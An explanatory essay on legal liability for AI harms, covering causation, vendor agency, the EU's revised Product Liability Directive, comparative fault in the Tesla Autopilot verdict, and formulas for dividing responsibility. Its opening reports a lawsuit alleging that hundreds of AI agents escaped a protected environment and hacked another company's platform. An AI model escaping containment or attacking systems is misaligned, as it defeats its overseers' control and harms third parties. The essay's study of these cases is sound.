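Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover this. The plaintiffs are suing five AI companies for a court order rather than damages.

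If a hacked organisation sued a developer for damages in California, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had chosen its own target, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Because the two arguments are similar, judges will have to decide when the second is just the first reworded. Each reported incident, however, makes it harder for later defendants to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

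### Proving the cause when nobody can explain the output

Och thinks causation may be the hardest part of these cases to prove. It may be that no one knows why the model produced an output, the same prompt may give a different answer another time, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone sues. People also often make decisions between the output and the harm.

The patient in the clinic case can avoid part of this problem by showing that the model wrote the wrong number and that a comparison with the prescription would have caught it, without explaining why the model made the error. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue, like MacKenzie, that this opacity need not defeat a claim, because much of tort law depends on whether conduct or a design was reasonable. Their argument is convincing when the complaint is about a missing safeguard, but less so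 when it is about the model itself, since a victim who wants to show that a better model was possible may have to show what was wrong with this one.

Experts can sometimes run a model thousands of times and compare error rates. If a careless update raised the rate of wrong doses from 2 to 3 in every 100,000 drafts, it caused one in three of the later errors. If 300 patients were injured, the update probably caused about 100 of the injuries, but no patient could show that theirs was more likely than not one of them, so all 300 could lose. If the rate had risen from 2 to 5, the update would account for three in five errors, and each patient would have a good case. American courts have used this reasoning, which requires the risk to have at least doubled, in disputes over drugs and toxic chemicals.

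The chatbot suits are difficult for a different reason. Usually nobody doubts what the chatbot wrote, because the company has the conversation on file, but the parties dispute what the user would have done without it. In California the Raines must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death and that the death would not have happened anyway, though they do not have to prove that it was the only cause. Both sides rely on the same chat history, OpenAI to argue that the boy was already in danger and the family to argue that the chats made him act.

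Two medical cases involve more concrete advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* concerns a woman who died after the chatbot allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If her parents can show that she followed the schedule, doctors can testify about whether it was dangerous without knowing about language models.

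### Workday and the vendor as agent

Employment law offers a different way to hold a vendor liable, because American discrimination laws apply to employers' agents as well as to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, not the employers. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

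In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that the employers delegated part of their traditional hiring function to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. The judge distinguished this software from spreadsheets and email, to which employers don't delegate such decisions. She rejected his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but the law also covers practices that disadvantage a protected group more than others without good reason. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

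The legal agent here is the company that sells the software, so courts don't have to decide whether software can agree to anything. The theory also extends liability to the party that can fix the problem, since Workday could compare rejection rates across thousands of employers, while each employer sees only its own applicants. The theory is less useful outside discrimination law, because a vendor is already liable for its own negligence in an ordinary injury claim.

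### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still debating. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

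The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider its ability to learn after release. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from updates under its control. Companies that make defective components can also be liable, and these could include model developers.

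Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
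- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the victim may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. A developer could hardly use this defence for invented facts, because they are among the best-known faults of language models.

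Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the victim stays the same, although the company may be able to recover some of the compensation from the third party. Courts can reduce the compensation only for the fault of the victim or of someone the victim is responsible for. A nurse's failure to check the draft therefore would not reduce what a vendor owes an injured patient. OpenAI could still argue that a user who was harmed was partly at fault.

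The directive covers software but not information, so whether it covers a chatbot's output is still disputed. In *VI v. KRONE* (2021), decided under the old rules, a reader was injured after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have said minutes. The EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company could argue that its chatbot's bad advice is like the newspaper's. The better answer is that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas a chatbot generates it, and failing to do that safely is a fault in the software. No court has yet decided the question under the new directive.

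It compensates individuals only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's air fare, or discrimination like Mobley's. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI.

### Britain and the US Senate

English law has no comparable reform. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consulted on a draft of its statement until February 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* summarises the Taskforce's position. Companies that develop or deploy AI are generally liable only if they are negligent. The exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable without fault for physical harm from defective products, but it is unclear how the Act applies to software. The Law Commission is reviewing the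 Act.

The draft was harder on victims of financial loss. A company owes a duty to prevent such loss only if it has a special relationship with the victim, which usually means a contract. A developer whose model gives a stranger bad investment advice through another firm's app may therefore owe that person no duty. The law firm's David McIlwaine expects that English judges may develop their own presumptions of causation for cases where an AI system's opacity makes it hard to prove, much as the EU has done by statute.

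In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

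### One rule for AI or several

Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts should choose between negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation according to how the AI is used and the type of harm. They think a single rule would usually prove unworkable, whether it treated all AI as a product, treated it all as a service, or gave it the kind of immunity that American websites have for their users' posts. Their approach goes against the historical trend in tort law, which has moved from many special rules towards a general standard of care.

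The cases so far support them. Asking whether ChatGPT has a defective design makes sense for a dangerous medication schedule but is awkward for a false statement about a radio host, where defamation law has long balanced reputation against free speech. The question would not fit Mobley's complaint either, which is about unequal treatment.

A single chatbot can answer questions about a headache, a tax return and a former colleague, and each answer may fall under a different liability rule. Lawyers will dispute which rule applies, and a developer would find its total exposure hard to predict and insure. But a newspaper publisher already faces different rules for a false story, a copied photograph and a delivery van that hits a cyclist. Choosing the rule will be hardest where advice leads to physical injury, because a court could reasonably treat the advice as either information or a product.

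### The clinic's vendor and its developer

The clinic's vendor has a weak defense, because a wrong dose was foreseeable and a simple check against the prescription would have caught this one. A patient could argue that leaving out the check was careless or a design defect.

The vendor would blame the nurse. It might argue that it sold the tool on the understanding that a professional would check every draft, and that the nurse's failure was an intervening act. This would probably reduce its share of the blame in most American states, but it is unlikely to clear the vendor, because the maker of such a tool should expect nurses to be hurried. The argument would be weaker if the vendor had advertised that the tool lets one nurse approve 400 drafts a shift. A warning to the clinic that the tool misplaces decimal points would help the vendor more, since makers of drugs and medical devices can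 generally meet their duty by warning the professional instead of the patient, but it would also prove that the vendor knew about the fault.

The developer has a better defence. It supplied a general model that thousands of firms use for many purposes, and American law does not usually hold the maker of a sound component responsible for someone else's unsuitable use of it. That protection may not cover a developer that helps build the product. In *Garcia*, Google was sued over its alleged part in building Character.AI. Judge Conway indicated that merely making similar technology public would not have been enough, but she let the claim proceed because Google had allegedly contributed its own models and helped to integrate them. By that reasoning, a developer that only sold access to its model would probably be safe, while one that had fine-tuned it on dosing instructions for this vendor might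 not be.

A claim over the personalised dose that was 15% too high is harder to win. No prescription existed to compare it with, so the American patient would need to show that a safer design was feasible. If the tool was already more accurate than doctors and nobody had built a better one, the claim would probably fail. Under the new European rules, the patient could ask for the vendor's test data and rely on the presumptions, and the nurse's approval would not reduce the compensation. But the patient would still have to persuade the court that a tool more accurate than doctors is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

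## How courts divide fault and who pays

If the patient in the clinic case wins against the clinic, the vendor and the developer, the jury will usually have to divide responsibility among them. Barker, in *Apportionment in Private Law*, describes this sharing as a fairly recent change from all-or-nothing civil liability. Under the older rule, a patient whose own carelessness had played even a small part usually collected nothing. Under the newer system, called comparative responsibility, the jury sets each party's percentage, and state law determines who covers the share of a party that cannot pay.

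### The questions on the verdict form

The judge may give jurors a special verdict form, a list of questions to answer in order before they assign percentages of fault. The *Special Verdict Form* for a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, who crashed in a Tesla Model X in 2018, asks whether the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected and whether its design was a substantial factor in his death. It then asks whether Huang was negligent. Tesla settled the case in 2024, before a jury could answer these questions.

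A form for the clinic case might ask:

1. Was the clinic negligent, either directly or through its nurse? Was the vendor's tool defective? Was the developer negligent?
2. Was each of these failures a substantial factor in the overdose?
3. Was the patient negligent, and did that contribute to the harm?
4. What percentage of the responsibility belongs to each party that got a "yes", so that the total is 100%?
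5. How large is the patient's whole loss?

The jurors state the full loss, $1,000,000, and the judge then applies the percentages, so that they don't both reduce the sum. Suppose the developer had fine-tuned its model on dosing instructions for this vendor, which makes the developer easier to hold liable, and the jurors assign 50% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the developer. The clinic's half can include the nurse's fault. If the jurors assigned 20% to the nurse for missing the error and 30% to the clinic for allowing 72 seconds per draft, the clinic would still owe half, because it is liable for its employee's fault.

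The AI tool is not listed on the verdict form. In many states jurors can assign a percentage of fault to someone the victim has not sued, as the Florida Supreme Court confirmed in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), but only if that someone is a person or an organisation. Without that limit, defendants would have a strong incentive to list the tool. If the jurors then assigned 40% to the tool, 30% to the clinic, 18% to the vendor and 12% to the developer, the patient could be unable to collect $400,000 of the loss, because the tool owns nothing.

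Jurors who think the tool was mostly to blame therefore have to decide whose choices its error reflects. Dividing the tool's 40% among the other parties in proportion to their shares produces the split of 50%, 30% and 20%. Assigning all of it to the vendor, which designed the tool, raises the vendor's share from 18% to 58%. The law has no formula for this step. The choice could matter often, since many mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gave the AI system some of the fault.

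### What jurors weigh

Most judges tell jurors little about how to set each person's percentage of fault. The fullest guidance is in the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Section 8 lists two factors. The first is the nature of each person's risk-creating conduct, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

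Under the first factor, a vendor that had read reports of misplaced decimal points and shipped the tool anyway deserves a larger share of the fault than one that had tested it carefully and missed the defect. Similarly, a clinic manager who knew that nurses were approving drafts unread deserves a larger share than one who had been told by the nurses that everything was fine.

The second factor, which is harder to apply, concerns how directly a party's conduct led to the harm and whether this was the kind of harm that made the conduct risky. It can't mean the fraction of the overdose that each party physically caused, because the overdose needed both the model's error and the nurse's approval. The nurse's approval sent the wrong dose to the patient within minutes. The developer chose the training data perhaps a year earlier, and the vendor and the clinic had several chances to catch the effects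 of that choice.

The factors can conflict. A developer that knowingly used bad data did something worse than a tired nurse, but its conduct was further from the injury. The institute does not say how much weight each factor should get, so one jury might assign the developer 20% of the fault and another 40% on the same evidence.

Comparing a careless person with a defective product is also difficult, because in principle a maker can be liable for a defect without having done anything wrong. The American Law Institute's *Third Restatement § 17*, from its volume on product liability, nevertheless divides responsibility among the victim, the sellers of defective products and everyone else involved. The California Supreme Court had already taken this view in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), in which a driver fell out of his car when the door opened in a crash. General Motors pointed out that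 he had not worn his seat belt, and the court allowed juries to reduce compensation when a victim's own carelessness contributed to the harm.

Comparing fault is most artificial when no care could have prevented the flaw, as with a hairline crack in a bottle. It is easier for AI tools because their flaws are mostly design defects. The jury has already considered whether the vendor should have chosen a safer design, so it can compare that choice with the nurse's.

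### When the victim was careless too

Suppose the patient had taken the same drug for years, noticed that the new instructions said ten times the usual dose, and followed them without calling the clinic. If the jurors give the patient 10%, nearly every state will deduct at least $100,000 from the $1,000,000. What happens at higher percentages depends on the state:

- In pure comparative states, such as California and New York, a patient who was 67% responsible still collects 33% of the loss.
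- Most states cut victims off at around half. In some of them a victim at exactly 50% collects half, and in others nothing.
- Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep the old rule, under which 10% is usually enough to lose everything.

These cut-offs will matter in the chatbot suits, where the person who died or fell ill was also the user. Adam Raine's parents would collect less in California if a jury accepted part of OpenAI's argument that he misused ChatGPT. In a state with a 50% cut-off, the same argument could end a family's claim.

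### Who pays when one party cannot

If the clinic, the vendor and the developer are all solvent, the clinic ends up paying $500,000, the vendor $300,000 and the developer $200,000. States differ over what happens if the vendor has gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a realistic worry in lawsuits against young AI companies.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. The patient collects $500,000 from the clinic and $200,000 from the developer and loses the other $300,000.

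Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole $1,000,000 from any liable party. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes this rule in Pennsylvania, where a victim could collect the entire judgment from any one wrongdoer, but only once. A party that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which is called contribution. If the clinic pays everything, it can recover $200,000 from the developer, but its $300,000 claim against the vendor is worth little. Unless the court spreads that loss, the clinic ends up paying $800,000.

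Under reallocation, the court divides the missing $300,000 between the remaining parties in proportion to their percentages, here 50 to 20. The clinic takes five-sevenths, or $214,286, and the developer takes two-sevenths, or $85,714. With their original shares, the clinic pays a total of $714,286 and the developer pays $285,714.

| Rule, with the vendor insolvent | Clinic pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
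|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint and several, with contribution | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reallocation | $714,286 | $285,714 | $1,000,000 |

A careless patient can also have to absorb part of an unpaid share. If the shares were 10% for the patient, 45% for the clinic, 27% for the vendor and 18% for the developer, the other three would cover the vendor's unpaid $270,000 in proportion to their own shares. The patient would bear $36,986 of it and collect $863,014.

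Many states mix these rules. Since 2011, Pennsylvania has kept joint and several liability mainly for defendants with at least 60% of the responsibility. Iowa applies it to defendants with at least 50%, and only for economic losses such as medical bills. The clinic, at 50%, would fall below Pennsylvania's threshold but meet Iowa's. In California, any liable defendant can be made to pay all of the economic losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's loss were economic, the patient would collect all of that and 70% of the remaining $400,000, for a total of $880,000.

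Defenders of several liability object that a developer with 1% of the responsibility could end up paying for everyone. That would be unfair, but someone has to bear an insolvent vendor's share, and a company whose failure helped cause the injury has more reason to bear it than a patient who did nothing wrong. Reallocation is the better compromise because it protects the patient without making the final loss depend on whom the patient sues. It also gives a developer a reason to check whether its customers can pay for the harm they cause. The European Union's new product rules protect the victim from such shortfalls too.

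A settlement can change how much the patient collects and how much the other defendants owe. Suppose the vendor is solvent but settles with the patient before trial for $100,000, and the jury later assigns it 30% of the fault. Under several liability, the clinic and the developer still pay a total of $700,000, so the patient receives $800,000. Some states with joint liability instead subtract only the vendor's $100,000 from the damages, so the other two owe $900,000.

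All of this concerns a single injury that nobody can divide by cause. If a second hospital had worsened the patient's condition by treating it late, and doctors could tell which damage came from the delay, that hospital would pay only for that damage. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* argues that courts became hostile to dividing harm by cause. Victims once had to prove how much harm each defendant caused, but courts later made defendants prove their own share or risk paying for the whole. That change helps people injured by a chain of AI companies, because victims rarely have records showing which company did what.

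### The crash on Card Sound Road

The best-known American verdict to divide fault between a person and an automated system concerns George McGee, who was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver had to stay ready to steer and brake.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes evidence that weakened both sides' cases. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62, and about a minute before the crash the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet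 Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking". He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that the car could not drive itself and that reacting to stop signs was his job. In the three months he had owned the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

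That record counted against Tesla too, because the company had logged the misuse and done little about it. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, yet the software let drivers turn it on anywhere, including Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs said Cadillac already restricted its own system to suitable roads. In 2017 federal crash investigators had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, adopt such limits and better ways of checking drivers' attention. The car had also detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither braked nor sounded a warning.

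McGee said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. He testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). The plaintiffs blamed that trust partly on Tesla's marketing, including the name Autopilot. Tesla's survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. But there was no evidence that McGee had heard the optimistic public statements of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

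The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case was causation. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that drivers without it also run that stop sign. Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause. It said its automatic braking was built to avoid vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator.

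Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims for defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but sent the design and warning claims to a jury. Under Florida law, a cause doesn't have to be the only or main one. The plaintiffs had enough evidence that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, and they did not have to rule out every possibility that he would have acted the same way without it.

### The verdict and the money

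In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had settled separately with the victims, but the verdict form still listed him.

The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, $129 million in all. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million. Florida mostly abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's $86.43 million share. The victims have only whatever he paid in his settlement toward that share. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

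The two factors in the American Law Institute's volume account for the 67–33 split fairly well, though a Florida jury need not use them. McGee knowingly broke a rule seconds before the crash. Tesla also knew of a risk, from the investigators' recommendations and its own logs, but its choices came earlier and caused harm only through drivers like McGee.

In its motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), the company argued that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. It objected that the jury had awarded Angulo $16 million more than his lawyers requested, and asked for total compensation to be cut to $69 million, which would have reduced its share to $23 million. It also said evidence about Musk and missing crash data had turned the jurors against it. Judge Bloom denied the motion in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal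 Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and the punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the award. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation, but the two sides disagree about whether that means all the compensation or only Tesla's share. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), supporting Tesla, argues for using Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would allow $127.71 million. Under Judge Bloom's approach, it argues, a company with 1% of the responsibility for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

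*Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2023) supports the Chamber's position. The jury in that case found a loss of $300,000 and held the company 50% responsible, and the Florida Supreme Court compared the $16 million in punitive damages with the company's $150,000 share. Judge Bloom's approach has some merit, since McGee's carelessness did not make Tesla's conduct any better, but *Coates* makes a reduction likely if the award against Tesla survives at all.

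The punitive damages award may be overturned. Florida law allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes a weaker argument, that Tesla should not face punitive damages when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. A company can be grossly negligent and still bear a minority of the fault, just as a drunk driver can collide with a drunker one. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama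 and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla, and that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies like Tesla died in committee in March 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

### How far one verdict reaches

*Benavides* shows that a jury can blame a user who admits his mistake and still hold the company liable for encouraging it. An injured patient's lawyer could similarly argue that the nurse was careless and that the clinic's vendor built a tool that made such carelessness likely.

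The verdict is much weaker evidence about the percentages of fault. It binds no other court, and jurors don't give reasons, so nobody knows whether they objected to the missing road limits, the weak attention checks or the warnings. They also heard that Tesla had failed to hand over crash data. Tesla called this a mistake, but Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Some of the 33% may reflect the jurors' opinion of what Tesla did after the crash rather than its part in causing it.

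McGee's absence as a defendant probably distorted the split of fault less than one might expect. He testified, but as a non-party he could not argue for a smaller share. The plaintiffs, however, had a strong reason to keep his share down, because they lost $1.29 million for every percentage point of fault that moved from Tesla to McGee.

It also matters that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, the jury found Tesla not to blame. The school's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that a driver with McGee's 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states. Florida adopted such a cut-off in 2023. With the same split of fault, Tesla could therefore owe a pedestrian tens of millions of dollars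 and the driver nothing.

More verdicts would help show whether 33% is typical, but few are likely. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that courts often dismiss crash suits against Tesla or the company settles them. Tesla settled another in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. That suit concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine. The judge had already held that the name Autopilot was "plausibly misleading", and a jury would have heard about Musk's claims. The settlement terms are confidential, so they don't show how the parties would have divided the blame.

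### Whether the percentages mean anything

Critics of comparative responsibility say that it compares things that have no common unit. Justice Bernard Jefferson, disagreeing with the majority in *Daly*, wrote that asking jurors to compare a driver's negligence with a defective door was like asking them to add a quart of milk to a three-foot metal bar and work out each one's percentage of the total. McGee's conduct likewise could not be measured in the same terms as the design of Tesla's attention checks. The evidence would have supported a split of 80% to McGee and 20% to Tesla just as well, and the victims would have lost another $16.8 million.

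The usual reply is that juries have long compared unlike faults. Under a federal law of 1908, they weigh a railway's negligence against that of its injured workers. In sailors' claims over unseaworthy ships, courts reduce damages for the sailor's own carelessness even though the shipowner is liable without fault. In an ordinary collision, jurors may have to compare one driver's speeding with another's failure to signal. Jurors also put a sum of money on pain, which, like fault, has no unit of measurement.

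This reply shows that the practice is workable, but not that the percentages are accurate. The better defence is that the alternatives also assign percentages. Making Tesla pay everything or nothing would have treated its share as 100% or 0%, and both are further than 33% from any sensible view of the evidence. Equal shares would ignore the clear difference between a driver who was not paying attention and a company that had made inattention easy.

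Juries can judge rough proportions of fault but not exact percentages. Few people who read the evidence in *Benavides* would put Tesla's share above McGee's, but nobody could explain why it should be 33% and not 28%. The law often treats these numbers as exact, though. A victim at 49% fault may collect about half of the damages while one at 51% collects nothing, and a clinic at 50% may owe either half of a patient's medical bills or all of them. Researchers have proposed formulas for calculating how much a person and an AI system each contributed. These would make the figures more consistent, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a contribution. Sliding rules such as pure comparative responsibility and reallocation suit rough numbers better than cut-offs do, because a two-point error by the jury changes the payment by only about two points.

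## Measuring each party's contribution

The jurors in *Benavides* had no method for getting from the evidence to 67% and 33%. Computer scientists, economists and engineers have proposed formulas that measure causal responsibility, which is how much difference a party's conduct made to the outcome. The results depend heavily on whom the analyst counts as a party and what the analyst decides each party should have done.

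### How many changes make an act decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. They therefore count how many other things would have to change before an act became decisive. The act's degree of responsibility is

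1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes that would do it. At 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before a remaining vote decides the election, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. At 6–5, k is zero and each winning voter has a degree of 1. An act that was not a cause at all gets 0.

Suppose a clinic sends out a draft if either of two nurses approves it, and both approve a draft with a wrong dose. Neither approval was decisive, but each would have been if the other nurse had refused, so each nurse has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the clinic requires both approvals, either nurse could have stopped the draft by refusing, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

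The measure is poor at dividing a loss. In the ordinary clinic case, the overdose would not have happened without both the tool's wrong number and the nurse's approval, so each gets 1. The vendor's decision to leave out a check against the prescription would also get 1 if that check would have caught the error. These scores add up to more than 1, and they would be the same whether the tool errs every day or erred only once.

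The score also depends on how the analyst describes the events. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model that records only who threw gives Suzy 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit gives her 1, or 1/2 if the analyst rules out the possibility that Billy throws and misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal. Under this definition, a nurse's approval of a draft without reading it would stand out as a cause much more in a clinic where nurses read every draft than in one where nobody does.

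Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A nurse who believed that one draft in 10,000 contained a harmful dose would have a degree of blame of 1/10,000 for approving one unread. If the vendor had sent a warning that should have led the nurse to expect one in 100, the degree of blame based on that expectation would be 1/100. Chockler and Halpern leave it to the law to decide whether to use the belief the nurse held or the one the nurse should have held. Their definition also leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral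 blame.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for sharing what a group produces together. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies it to damages. The analyst works out how much harm each possible combination of failures would cause, then introduces the failures one at a time and records how much each one increases the harm. A party's share is the average increase from its failure over all possible orders.

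The probabilities in this clinic example are invented. If the AI tool and the nurse both do their jobs, the patient comes to no harm. If only the tool fails, the probability of harm is 0.2, because even a careful nurse misses some wrong doses. If only the nurse fails, it is 0.05, because the unread draft may not account for an allergy missing from the tool's records. If both fail, it is 0.9.

- If the tool's failure comes first, it adds 0.2 and the nurse's adds the remaining 0.7.
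- If the nurse's failure comes first, it adds 0.05 and the tool's adds the remaining 0.85.

The tool's value is the average of 0.2 and 0.85, which is 0.525. The nurse's is the average of 0.7 and 0.05, which is 0.375. The two values add up to 0.9, so the tool's share is about 58% and the nurse's is about 42%. Of a $1,000,000 loss, $583,333 would fall on whoever is responsible for the tool.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the whole, parties that make the same difference get the same share, and a party's share never falls when the difference it makes grows. The rule also works in some cases where the ordinary test of factual causation fails. Suppose two campers each carelessly let a fire escape, the fires merge, and the merged fire destroys a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. The lodge would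 have burned without either one of the campers, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, point out that someone can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it. The Shapley value gives each camper half of the responsibility.

The equal split is a convention, though. In the clinic, the tool's failure alone accounts for 0.2 of the 0.9 and the nurse's for 0.05. The other 0.65 exists only because both failed, and the Shapley value divides it equally between them, which no fact about the overdose requires. Ferey and Dehez regard a division as unobjectionable if each party pays at least for the harm it would have caused alone and at most for the harm it added. The nurse's share could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.7, or 6% to 78% of the loss.

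Courts choose within such a range by judging fault. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a bank employee whose leg had been weakened by polio fell on the bank's forecourt, and a hospital then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The English Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and charged it to the bank. It valued the amputation at £112,008 and charged 25% to the bank and 75% to the hospital trust, so the bank bore £81,947 in total and the trust £84,006. Ferey and Dehez show that this division is a Shapley value with unequal weights. With equal weights, the bank would have borne £109,949. The judges set unequal weights because they thought the doctors were much more responsible than the bank for the amputation.

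### Moving the baseline

The Shapley value compares what each party did with what it should have done, so the standard of proper conduct affects the result. Suppose the nurse approved the draft unread and the clinic figures stay the same, except for how well a nurse who did the job properly would have protected the patient from the tool's error.

| What the nurse should have done | Harm if only the tool fails | Tool's share | Nurse's share |
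|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each dose with the prescription | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Read the draft with ordinary care | 0.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Skim the draft in 72 seconds | 0.6 | 81% | 19% |

The vendor's lawyer would argue for the first row and the nurse's lawyer for the last. This is the familiar dispute over what reasonable care required, and the formula cannot settle it.

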